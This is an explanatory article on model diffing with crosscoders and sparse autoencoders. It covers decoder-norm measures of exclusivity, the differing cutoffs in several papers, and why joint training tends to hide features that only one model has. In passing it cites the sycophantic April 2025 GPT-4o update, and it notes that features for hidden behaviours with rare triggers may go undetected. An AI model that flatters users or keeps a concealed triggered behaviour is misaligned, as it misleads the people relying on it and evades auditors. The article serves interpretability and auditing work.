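# Finding features unique to one model with crosscoders and other shared dictionaries

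## Background: features, sparse dictionaries and comparing two models

Model diffing compares two AI models by their internal workings rather than by the answers they give. People usually do this when a new model is released and they need to find out what it contains that an older, fairly well understood model lacks. They don't know in advance what to look for, so standard evaluations, which measure only what their designers thought to measure, are poorly suited to the task.

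Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken comparing two models to version control, where a programmer reviews the lines that changed instead of rereading the whole program. They hope to catch "unknown unknowns", tendencies that no existing test covers. Their example is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made OpenAI's model overly sycophantic. They suggest that a comparison with the earlier version might have flagged the change before release. That comparison is hypothetical, so it illustrates the method's purpose but is not evidence that the method works.

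Much of this work uses the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in a preliminary research note. A crosscoder is a single dictionary of concepts learned from two models at once, so a researcher can compare the models entry by entry. Auditors most want the entries that belong to only one model, but the crosscoder handles these worst. The reasons stem from how such dictionaries work for a single model.

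### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector or activation. Researchers often take it from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. There, the activation has 2,880 numbers in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 4,096 in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

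A single number in the list seldom means anything on its own. The field's working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes an activation as the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where w₁, w₂, … are the directions of the concepts present and f₁, f₂, … are their strengths. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is roughly the vector for "queen".

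From here on, a feature is a concept that a model represents as a direction in its activations. Beyond that, the definition is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but warned against settling on one too early. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also cites recent findings of exceptions to the hypothesis, in which some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. A method that looks only for directions may capture such a feature only in pieces or miss it.

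A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models fit in the extra features by letting their directions overlap a little. This works because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, so reading off one feature also picks up traces of the others. Interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

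*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), illustrates this with three features whose directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −½. A ReLU, a common operation that turns negative numbers into zero, removes both false readings, so recovery is exact. If all three features are equally active, they cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one on which nothing was active.

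In another of their examples, two features share a single dimension, one pointing up and the other down. If each is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, a readout with a ReLU recovers about 99 per cent of the variance of each. The best linear readout recovers only 50 per cent, however rare the features become. A weak linear signal is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a feature.

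These ideas are widely used, but they may not fully hold in large models. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They chose the features in those networks, so they could check their results against them, but nobody has a list of the true features in a trained language model.

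### From features to latents

If superposition is right, single neurons will respond to several unrelated features, so a researcher has to infer the features' directions from a large sample of activations. A sparse dictionary is the result of such an inference. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent and is meant to capture one feature, so a latent is a guess about the model rather than a part of it.

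Jiralerspong and Bricken use "feature" for both a feature of the network and a latent in the dictionary, as do Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. A sentence about a feature unique to one model can therefore sound like a fact about the model when it is so far only a fact about the dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) write about "latents" in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, a practice worth adopting because latents often match the network's features imperfectly. Shi and colleagues point out that a dictionary can split one feature of the network into several latents and still score well on the usual evaluations.

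The standard dictionary for one model is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It works on one activation x at a time:

1. An encoder multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights and adds a learned offset. This yields one number per latent, an estimate of how strongly that latent is present.
2. A sparsity rule sets nearly all of these numbers to zero. The survivors are the latent activations fᵢ.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activation. Each latent has its own decoder vector dᵢ, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the fᵢdᵢ plus another learned offset.
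4. Training compares x̂ with x and adjusts all the weights to shrink the difference, over many millions of activations.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form of the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f) + α·L_aux

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) penalises using many latents, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. L_aux is an optional term that helps latents that have stopped activating become active again. Sparsity trades off against reconstruction error because a dictionary of a given size can reconstruct x more accurately if more latents may contribute.

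### Two ways of keeping few latents active

Ideally S(f) would count the active latents, but a count provides no gradient for training. The older solution is the L1 penalty, a term proportional to how strongly the latents activate. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues write it as Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, the sum of each activation times the length of its decoder vector. Without the length factor, halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

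BatchTopK drops the sparsity penalty. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k largest activations in the whole batch and sets the rest to zero, where k is the chosen average number of active features per input. Its predecessor, TopK, keeps exactly k for every input.

In this example, a dictionary has four latents with perpendicular decoder vectors of length 1. The first column below gives the strength of each latent in two inputs. Under L1 with λ = 1, a latent present at strength a has the activation f that minimises (a − f)² + f, which is a − ½, or zero if a is less than ½.

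| | Strength present | L1, λ = 1 | TopK, k = 2 | BatchTopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 5.0, 3.0, 2.5, 0.4 | 4.5, 2.5, 2.0, 0 | 5.0, 3.0, 0, 0 | 5.0, 3.0, 2.5, 0 |
| Input 2 | 2.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0, 0.3, 0, 0 | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 |

L1 selects sensible latents here but makes each one half a unit too weak. TopK doesn't change the values, but it drops a latent of strength 2.5 from the first input while keeping one of 0.3 in the second. BatchTopK keeps three latents for the first input and one for the second, all at full strength. Both L1 and BatchTopK disadvantage a feature that is always faint.

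After training, there may be no batch to compare within, so Bussmann and colleagues replace the rule with a fixed threshold. They set it by taking the smallest surviving activation in each batch and averaging over many batches. The batch in the table would contribute 2.0. In their tests on two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK generally rebuilt activations better than TopK at the same average number of latents, and individual inputs used from one to more than eighty latents. They did not directly measure whether people find the latents easier to understand.

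A dictionary's size limits how many different features can have their own latent, and k limits how many latents can help describe one activation. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 131,072 latents with k = 200, so about 0.15 per cent of the dictionary is active at a time. Even a dictionary of that size is small compared with the number of features a language model represents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues judge that even their largest SAEs come nowhere close to capturing everything the model represents. Features without their own latent end up in the reconstruction error or spread across latents for other features.

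### Measures of a dictionary and its latents

The basic measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken report 0.817, so 18.3 per cent of the variance is missing from their reconstructions. We can't tell from this number what the missing part contains, and a rare feature can matter a great deal to an auditor even if it adds almost nothing to the variance. They also report that 5 to 6 per cent of the dictionary in their runs consisted of dead latents, which they define as latents that have stayed at zero for 10 million tokens in a row.

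Researchers now mostly use another language model to find out what a latent stands for. Jiralerspong and Bricken showed Claude 4.1 Opus the ten passages on which a latent activated most strongly, with the relevant tokens marked, and had it write a short explanation. To test the explanation, they gave it to a judge, again Claude, along with the ten strongest passages and ten random ones, and asked it to pick out those that fit. The detection score is the share of passages the judge classified correctly. Guessing gives about 0.5, and they treat a latent as interpretable if it scores at least 0.8.

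This test is fairly lenient because random passages are easy to reject even with a vague explanation. Shi and colleagues also cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Even a latent with an excellent explanation may correspond to something the model never uses.

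Steering tests whether a latent's direction affects the model's behaviour. The experimenter adds the latent's decoder vector to the activations while the model runs, or subtracts it, and observes how the output changes. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's version, the new activation is x + α·s·dᵢ, where x is the original activation, dᵢ is the decoder vector and s is the latent's strongest activation in the training data. Setting α = 1 thus adds the vector at the latent's maximum natural strength, and a negative α subtracts it. If behaviour changes as the latent's explanation predicts, the direction has some causal influence on the output, though the model may not ordinarily rely on it in the same way.

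Researchers use the KL divergence to measure changes in a model's output without having people read and rate it. At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If P and Q are two such distributions, the divergence of Q from P is the sum over all tokens t of P(t)·log(P(t)/Q(t)). It is zero when P and Q are the same. For example, if P gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while Q gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. An experimenter can replace part of one model's activations with another's and use the divergence to measure how much of the gap between their predictions closes.

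### Two settings and two errors

Researchers diff models in two different situations. In one, they compare a base model with its own fine-tune, a version trained further, for example to turn a predictor of web text into a chat assistant. Minder and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so they expected its changes to be limited in scope. The two models also have the same layers and width. Some diffing methods work only in this situation. For example, stage-wise diffing, from Anthropic's online series of interpretability research, the Transformer Circuits Thread, requires two checkpoints of one model and the data that produced them.

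In the other situation, the models have different architectures, as when Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. A direction in one model then has no counterpart in the other until some procedure learns a translation between them, and the models' widths can differ. New releases often have new architectures, so an auditor is likely to face this situation.

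In either situation, a method can make two kinds of error. A *missed exclusive* is a feature that only one model has and that no exclusive latent captures, where an exclusive latent is one the method assigns to a single model. The dictionary may have no latent for the feature, or the feature may be part of a latent that counts as shared. A *false exclusive* is an exclusive latent whose feature is present in both models.

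Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that for safety work, missing a feature unique to one model is worse than wrongly flagging a shared one, because later tests such as steering can weed out false alarms. That seems right, but such features are scarce, so false alarms can outnumber them. In one of their synthetic tests, 102 of 2,048 concepts belonged to a single model. A method that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other 1,946 would raise 97 false alarms, nearly as many as the real differences.

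Wrongly flagged latents are also easier to detect than missed exclusive features. A researcher can check a flagged latent by looking for its feature in the other model. A missed feature has no flagged latent to check, so counting misses requires knowing beforehand what the method should have found. Researchers therefore use synthetic data or model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour.

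## How a crosscoder represents a feature that only one model has

If a researcher trains one SAE on model A and another on model B, both dictionaries may contain a latent for refusing a request, but nothing links the two latents. The researcher would have to match thousands of latents by comparing when they activate, and two runs can divide up the same activations differently because SAE training is random. Lindsey and colleagues had the same problem with SAEs trained on successive layers of a single model. Their crosscoder matches features during training because it has one shared list of latents, each with a decoder vector for every layer or model. A feature that only A has should then appear as a latent whose decoder vector for B has shrunk to zero.

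### Two encoders, one activation value, two decoders

With two models, a crosscoder works as follows:

1. The researcher runs the same text through A and B and records both models' activations at a chosen layer. For each token this gives a pair, xᴬ and xᴮ, which is one training example.
2. Each model has its own encoder. For latent i, A's encoder computes one number from xᴬ and B's encoder computes one from xᴮ. The crosscoder adds the two numbers and a learned offset, then applies a ReLU. The result is a single activation value, fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢᴬ·xᴬ + eᵢᴮ·xᴮ + bᵢ).
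3. Each model also has its own decoder. The reconstruction of A's activation, x̂ᴬ, is the sum of the fᵢdᵢᴬ plus an offset, and x̂ᴮ is the sum of the fᵢdᵢᴮ plus another offset. Both sums use the same fᵢ.

Here is a made-up example with two latents and activations of only two numbers, leaving out the offsets:

| Latent | Activation f | dᴬ | dᴮ | Adds to x̂ᴬ | Adds to x̂ᴮ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
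| 1 | 3 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (3, 0) | (2.4, 1.8) |
| 2 | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |

The reconstructions are (3, 2) for A and (2.4, 1.8) for B. Latent 1 is shared, although it points in a different direction in each model. Whether a latent is exclusive depends only on its decoders, so latent 2 is exclusive to A even though both models share its activation of 2. That activation adds nothing to B's reconstruction, but it may depend partly on xᴮ because B's encoder can still contribute to it.

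Because each latent has one activation value for both models, a crosscoder treats two directions, one in each model, as the same feature if they are active on the same inputs, even if the directions differ. It therefore cannot represent a concept being active in A and inactive in B on the same sentence. Fine-tuning can easily cause this by making a model apply an old concept in new situations. Lindsey and colleagues suggest finding such cases by applying the base model's SAE to both models and looking for latents that are active in only one of them on a given prompt. They suspect that the crosscoder is the better choice when fine-tuning has used a larger share of the total computation, because fine-tuning is then more likely to have produced new concepts.

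### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

The crosscoder's loss has a reconstruction error for each model and an L1 penalty. In the form that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give, averaged over the training data, it is

L = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

In the example above, each decoder vector has length 1 or 0, so the penalty is λ[3 × (1 + 1) + 2 × (1 + 0)], or 8λ.

The last term sums the two decoder lengths to encourage latents that are exclusive to one model. A simpler design would join xᴬ and xᴮ end to end and train an ordinary SAE on the long vector. This SAE would have the same encoders, decoders and reconstruction error as the crosscoder, but its penalty would use the length of the joined decoder vector, √(‖dᵢᴬ‖² + ‖dᵢᴮ‖²). Using this joint norm largely removes the pressure that produces exclusive latents.

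To see why, suppose a feature has strength 1 in A and 0.1 in B. Suppose also that its latent has activation 1 whenever the feature occurs, that both decoder vectors already point in the right direction, and that λ = 0.3. Training then only determines the lengths of the two decoder vectors.

With the summed penalty, the best length for each model's vector depends only on the feature's strength in that model. For a feature of strength s, the best length minimises (s − length)² + 0.3 × length, which gives s − 0.15, or zero if s is below 0.15. The lengths are 0.85 for A and exactly 0 for B, so the latent is exclusive to A. With the joint norm, the best solution shrinks both lengths by the same factor, to about 0.85 and 0.085, which keeps their ratio at ten to one and B's length above zero.

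The sum adds a penalty of λ per unit of activation for every unit of length in B's vector, whereas the joint norm barely penalizes a little length in B once A's vector is long. For example, shortening B's vector from 0.1 to 0 while A's stays at 0.9 lowers the sum from 1 to 0.9, but the joint norm only from about 0.906 to 0.9. B's vector could still be zero under the joint norm if B had none of the feature at all, but interference between features makes an exact zero unlikely in real activations.

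The joint norm also penalizes a shared latent less than two exclusive latents that together produce the same output. A shared latent with two decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of √2, or about 1.41, per unit of activation, while the two exclusive latents have a total penalty of 2. With the sum of the two norms, the penalty is 2 in both cases.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that, as this arithmetic suggests, summing the norms encourages exclusive latents but computing one norm over both models doesn't produce them. Lindsey and colleagues found, though, that the joint norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active latents, and they suggest that it may be preferable when nobody is looking for differences between models. All the experiments in their note used the sum.

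The same example shows a drawback of the summed penalty. Model B had the feature at a tenth of A's strength, but the dictionary gave it a norm of zero for B, so a zero norm doesn't prove that a feature is absent.

Minder and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK version of the crosscoder, which ranks latent activations by fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖). The summed lengths now affect only which activations are kept. The loss doesn't directly penalize keeping a short decoder vector, so training is less likely to remove one that slightly improves reconstruction.

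### The three groups

Lindsey and colleagues first tried model diffing with a crosscoder of 1 million latents, trained on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They wanted to know whether fine-tuning had added or removed features. When they compared the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors, the latents fell into three clear groups: those exclusive to the base model, those exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and a far larger shared group. Each exclusive group had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, so together they made up about 1 per cent of the dictionary.

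Some of the exclusive latents made sense. For example, a few exclusive to the base model represented human-assistant conversations at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But Lindsey and colleagues picked these examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. The clean split into groups was encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a penalty that pushes short vectors all the way to zero tends to leave few latents between "shared" and "exclusive", whatever the models are like.

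Researchers outside Anthropic soon repeated the experiment with publicly available models, training a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They used 400 million tokens, half from a general text collection and half from chat logs. The latents mostly fell into the same three groups. In a small set of examples, again picked by hand, one latent exclusive to the chat model seemed to activate at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's reply.

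The replication found about 225 latents exclusive to the chat model and only about 60 exclusive to the base model, whereas the two groups were about equal in the original work on Sonnet. The researchers couldn't say whether Gemma or their training setup caused the difference. For instance, they had replaced Gemma's official chat format with a simpler one because the official format often broke the base model, and some chat features may depend on the special tokens they left out.

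The equal numbers at Anthropic are arguably the stranger result, since there is no obvious reason why fine-tuning should remove as many features as it adds. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues repeatedly found near-identical numbers across comparisons. To test whether the crosscoder caused this, they made synthetic activations with known numbers of exclusive features in each model. The learned latents followed the true proportions, so the method doesn't force the two groups to be equal. Removing chat transcripts from the training data for the real models cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20 per cent, but the two groups remained nearly equal in size.

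Their most plausible explanation is that a shared latent has a single activation value for both models. For example, both models might represent refusals, but the fine-tuned model's feature might also respond to the wording of the user's request. The two features would then be active on different inputs, and one shared latent couldn't describe both. In another synthetic test, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues drew features from a common pool and varied how often each was active in both models at once. The crosscoder represented features that rarely coincided as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model. If this also happens in real models, some exclusive latents come in pairs that reflect a concept both models have but use on different inputs. An auditor would be wrong to read one latent in such a pair as a concept gained and the other as a concept lost.

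### Two measures of exclusivity

Researchers turn the two decoder lengths into a single number in one of two ways. The relative decoder norm is

R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

It is 1 for a latent with no decoder vector in B, 0 for one with none in A, and 0.5 when the lengths are equal. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use this measure. Minder and colleagues take the difference between the lengths, divide it by the larger one and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1:

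Δ = ½ × [(‖dᴬ‖ − ‖dᴮ‖) / max(‖dᴬ‖, ‖dᴮ‖) + 1]

Δ and R are equal at 0, 0.5 and 1, so their histograms look alike and readers can easily confuse the two measures. Everywhere else, Δ is further from 0.5 than R is. For a latent with lengths 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, R is 0.9 / 1.0 = 0.90, while Δ is ½ × (0.8 / 0.9 + 1), or about 0.94.

That gap is enough to change whether the latent counts as exclusive. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a latent exclusive if R is above 0.95 or below 0.05, and this latent does not qualify. It does qualify under the definition used by Minder and colleagues, which requires Δ to be at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Their cutoff is much looser when both are expressed as a ratio of lengths. An R of 0.95 means that one decoder vector is 19 times as long as the other, while a Δ of 0.9 means that it is 5 times as long.

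Both measures also depend on the scale of the activations. Minder and colleagues noticed that the chat model's activations were larger than the base model's, which shifted their whole histogram towards the chat model. Suppose A's activations are all 1.5 times as large as B's and nobody corrects for it. A feature that both models use equally then has an R of 0.6. Under the 19-fold rule, a latent needs an underlying ratio of only 12.7 to count as exclusive to A, but 28.5 to count as exclusive to B. Latents with a length of exactly zero are unaffected, but those near the cutoff are more likely to count as exclusive to the model with the larger activations. Normalising each model's activations before training largely avoids the problem.

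### Why counts from different papers don't compare

Two papers from 2026 use different rules. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared three open models with versions they had trained further on human preferences, using six methods. For each of the 18 runs, they fitted a mixture of bell curves to the distribution of R and used it to set the cutoffs between groups.

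In *CHRONOLENS*, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to study how the language of parliamentary debates has changed since 1803. They compared languages and historical periods inside one frozen model, rather than different models, but they also classified latents by decoder length. They called a latent specific to one language or period if its longest decoder vector was at least four times as long as the next longest.

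| Source | Rule for an exclusive latent | Length ratio needed | Latent with lengths 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | R above 0.95 or below 0.05 | 19 | Not exclusive |
| Minder and colleagues | Δ at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 | 5 | Exclusive |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Longest vector at least 4 times the next | 4 | Exclusive |
| Sinha and colleagues, further-trained model | R above 0.50 in 17 runs, 0.78 in one | 1 (3.6 in one run) | Exclusive |
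| Sinha and colleagues, original model | R below 0.40 in all runs | 1.5 | Exclusive |

The cutoffs that Sinha and colleagues report are so loose that they hardly measure exclusivity. With a cutoff of R above 0.50, a latent counts as exclusive to the further-trained model if its decoder vector is even slightly longer there than in the other model. In the same 17 runs, the lower edge of the "shared" band lies above its upper edge, so the mixture probably didn't find three separate groups. The recurring round values look more like preset limits than fitted ones. Between 94 and 97 per cent of the latents in these dictionaries were also dead, compared with the 5 to 6 per cent that Jiralerspong and Bricken reported for theirs. I would not read the paper's "aligned-only" latents as features that preference training created.

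Bhatia and colleagues use a similarly low ratio of 4, but they repeat the split at ratios of 2, 3, 6 and 8 to see whether their conclusions depend on that choice. They also train a second crosscoder on data with the languages or periods shuffled together, so that there is no systematic difference to find. They treat any analysis that relies on the split as unsupported unless the original crosscoder has at least twice as many specific latents as the shuffled one. Comparisons between two models could also use a similar control, because a crosscoder can produce some lopsided latents by chance.

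Counts of exclusive latents from different papers are therefore not comparable. Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on the same two Gemma models as the earlier replication, also at the middle layer, and counted 3,176 latents exclusive to the chat model, about 14 times the replication's 225. The two crosscoders came from different training runs with different settings, so we can't tell from the totals alone how much of the gap comes from the cutoff. Converting the cutoffs to length ratios puts them on the same scale, but dictionary size, sparsity rule, training data and normalisation still affect the count.

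### What the angle between the decoder vectors adds

A latent's decoder vectors in A and B may be equally long but point in quite different directions. R would still be 0.5, because it compares only their lengths, and the latent would count as shared. Researchers check for this with the cosine similarity, dᴬ·dᴮ / (‖dᴬ‖‖dᴮ‖), which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity is 0.8 for latent 1 in the earlier example.

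When one model is a fine-tune of the other, they start from the same activation space, so a direction should keep its meaning unless training changed it. In the Sonnet experiment, Lindsey and colleagues found that almost all shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors, but a few thousand had very low or even negative similarity. About as many latents were exclusive to either model, so an auditor who looked only at decoder vector lengths would have missed a comparable number of possible differences. In the Gemma replication, most shared latents were also well aligned, with a few clear exceptions.

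The meaning of a low cosine is less certain. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but did not investigate further. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues adopt a similar reading, "same features, used differently", and support it with synthetic data. When they rotated the shared features further between the two models, the cosines of the learned latents also fell. This shows that rotation can produce low cosines, but other causes remain possible. If A has one feature and B has an unrelated one that is active on the same inputs, a single latent can describe both, with a different direction in each model. That latent would look like one shared concept whose direction had changed, when it actually represents two exclusive features. In practice, many low-cosine latents responded to a single token, which makes them easier to inspect than the exclusive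 latents, where unrelated contexts often appear together.

Sinha and colleagues used the angle to compare training methods. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, many latents remained shared but had rotated. In Llama-3.2-3B, the accuracy of a linear classifier that used the model's activations to tell preferred answers from rejected ones also fell, from 84.4 to 80.3 per cent. They attribute the drop to the rotation but ran no experiment to test that link. Their boundaries between shared and exclusive latents are also doubtful, and those boundaries affected which latents they examined for rotation.

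The cosine adds little information about exclusive latents because it is undefined when dᴮ is zero, and the direction of dᴮ may be mostly noise when dᴮ is tiny.

The cosine also doesn't work for models that don't share an activation space. If their activations differ in width, as those of GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B do, the product dᴬ·dᴮ is undefined. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both have activations of 4,096 numbers, so a cosine can be computed, but it isn't meaningful because the seventh number in one model doesn't correspond to the seventh in the other. Rotating Llama's entire activation space and adjusting its weights to match would leave its behaviour unchanged but change every cosine with Qwen. The rotation wouldn't change any vector's length, so R and Δ can still be used for models with different architectures.

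## How joint training hides features that only one model has

A feature unique to model A is visible in the decoder lengths only if it gets its own latent and that latent's decoder vector for model B is at or near zero. Joint training makes both conditions less likely. A latent usually lowers the loss more when both models use it, so shared features tend to take up the available latents. A latent that does capture something unique to A can still acquire a nonzero decoder vector for B, because it often helps to reconstruct B's activations a little.

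### Shared features take the scarce entries

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute the preference for shared latents to the limited size of the dictionary. The L1 penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors, so a latent that both models use equally has twice the penalty of one that only model A uses. The shared latent also removes error from two reconstructions instead of one. If a feature is worth representing, the error removed exceeds the penalty, so the shared latent has twice the net gain.

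In the earlier example, the feature had strength 1, λ was 0.3, and the best decoder length was 0.85. Without a latent, the feature adds 1 to the squared error each time it occurs. With an exclusive latent, the remaining error is 0.0225 and the penalty is 0.255, so the latent lowers the loss by about 0.72. A shared latent lowers it by about 1.45.

In a large enough dictionary this difference has no effect, because both latents lower the loss and there is room for both. When the dictionary is too small to represent every feature, the latents go to the features that lower the loss most. A feature that only model A has can then displace a shared feature of the same strength only if it occurs more than twice as often. If the two occur equally often, it must be about 1.35 times as strong. The feature for a hidden behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger is therefore among the most likely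 to have no latent.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic activations. One crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 features, 300 of them shared and 75 exclusive to each model. Its shared and exclusive latents activated about equally often. Another had only 1,024 latents for 700 features, 500 of them shared and 100 exclusive to each model, and its exclusive latents activated more often than its shared ones. They infer that when latents are scarce, an exclusive feature has to be active more often than a shared one to get a latent.

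The smaller dictionary still had more latents than there were features, so every feature could have had one. But training doesn't assign one latent to each feature, and some latents may have died or duplicated others. The experiment also measured how often latents activated, which is only indirect evidence that exclusive features were missing. In a closer test, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that their crosscoders consistently learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones.

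### Frequent activations and mixed meanings

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. Exclusive latents activated roughly ten times as often as shared ones, and many of the exclusive latents responded to contexts with nothing obvious in common.

The limited number of dictionary entries can also explain why some exclusive latents have mixed meanings. A rare feature that only A has may reduce the training loss too little to get its own latent, but one latent that responds to several such features can reduce it enough. An auditor then finds a latent that is correctly marked as exclusive but can't work out what it stands for. This may be why Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents in their original experiment.

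The simplest version of the capacity argument predicts a factor of two, but the observed factor was about ten. Mixing several features into one latent would raise the rate further, but nobody has measured how much of the gap this explains.

This pattern does not hold everywhere. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared two five-layer language models that they had trained from scratch on the same data. One was a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and the other was a mixture-of-experts model (MoE), which sends each token through only some of them. Latents specific to the MoE activated more often than shared ones, as in the Claude comparison, but latents specific to the dense model activated less often. Their crosscoder included designated shared latents, which are meant to reduce the competition for entries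 and may have changed the rates. They also counted a latent as specific if Δ was below 0.3 or above 0.7, so one decoder vector needed to be only 1.67 times as long as the other. Even with these caveats, a high activation rate is not a dependable sign that a latent is exclusive.

### BatchTopK keeps the preference

L1 penalizes a shared latent twice as much as an exclusive one, but under BatchTopK an activation of either kind takes one of the batch's limited places. A shared latent can therefore remove twice the error for the same share of the budget, because it improves both models' reconstructions instead of one. A larger dictionary doesn't remove this pressure toward shared latents, because k limits the number of surviving activations however many latents there are.

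Ranking activations by fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖) adds to the problem. Suppose that, within each model, the latents' decoder directions are perpendicular to one another. A shared latent with an activation of 2 and two decoder vectors of length 1 has a score of 4 and removes 2² + 2² = 8 from the squared error. An exclusive latent with an activation of 3.5 and one decoder vector of length 1 removes more, 3.5² = 12.25, but its score is only 3.5. If the two compete for the last place, the rule keeps the shared latent and drops the exclusive one. The same happens whenever the exclusive latent's activation is between about 2.83 and 4.

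### Why a latent gets a decoder vector in a model that lacks its feature

Suppose that a latent has captured a feature that only A has. Training still has to set its decoder vector for B. Let f be the latent's activation, and let r be the part of B's activation that the offset and all the other latents leave unexplained. If the latent's decoder vector for B is d, the average squared error in B is

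E‖r − f d‖² = E‖r‖² − 2 d·E[f r] + ‖d‖² E[f²]

where E stands for the average over the training data. With f fixed, this is smallest when

dᴮ = E[f r] / E[f²]

which lowers B's error by ‖E[f r]‖² / E[f²]. If r averages zero, E[f r] is the covariance between the latent's activation and what is left over in B. The best decoder vector is therefore non-zero whenever the latent's activation correlates with anything left over in B. The formula doesn't require B to have the feature.

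For example, suppose that A has a feature for defending a government's official position and B doesn't, but B has a feature for that country's politics that no other latent captures. The latent for A's feature has activation 1 whenever it is active, and in half of those cases B's politics feature is present with strength 1. The formula then gives dᴮ half the length of the politics feature's direction. If that direction and dᴬ both have length 1, R is 0.67, so the latent counts as shared under both the 19-fold rule of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues and the 5-fold rule of Minder and colleagues. It would count as unique to A under the 19-fold rule only if the politics feature were present in at most about 5 per cent of the cases where the latent is active.

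Unlike the L1 penalty, BatchTopK doesn't push a small dᴮ to zero. Real dictionaries also leave plenty of variance unexplained, and a latent with a small dᴮ can help reconstruct it. Jiralerspong and Bricken's reconstructions, for example, miss 18.3 per cent of the variance.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's standard crosscoder, which used BatchTopK, behaved as the formula suggests. Of its 131,072 latents, they took the 500 that leaned most towards Llama and the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen. Even these had non-zero decoder vectors in the other model. The mean R was 0.888 for the Llama group and 0.165 for the Qwen group, which correspond to length ratios of about 8 and 5, so a typical latent in either group would fail the 19-fold rule. Some of these latents may represent features that both models have to different degrees, so the numbers alone don't prove that the matches are spurious.

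The crosscoder also found only one broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. A crosscoder with entries reserved for each model found narrower latents as well, including one on the sovereignty of Taiwan. Those narrower latents didn't appear in every training run, so this comparison is suggestive at most.

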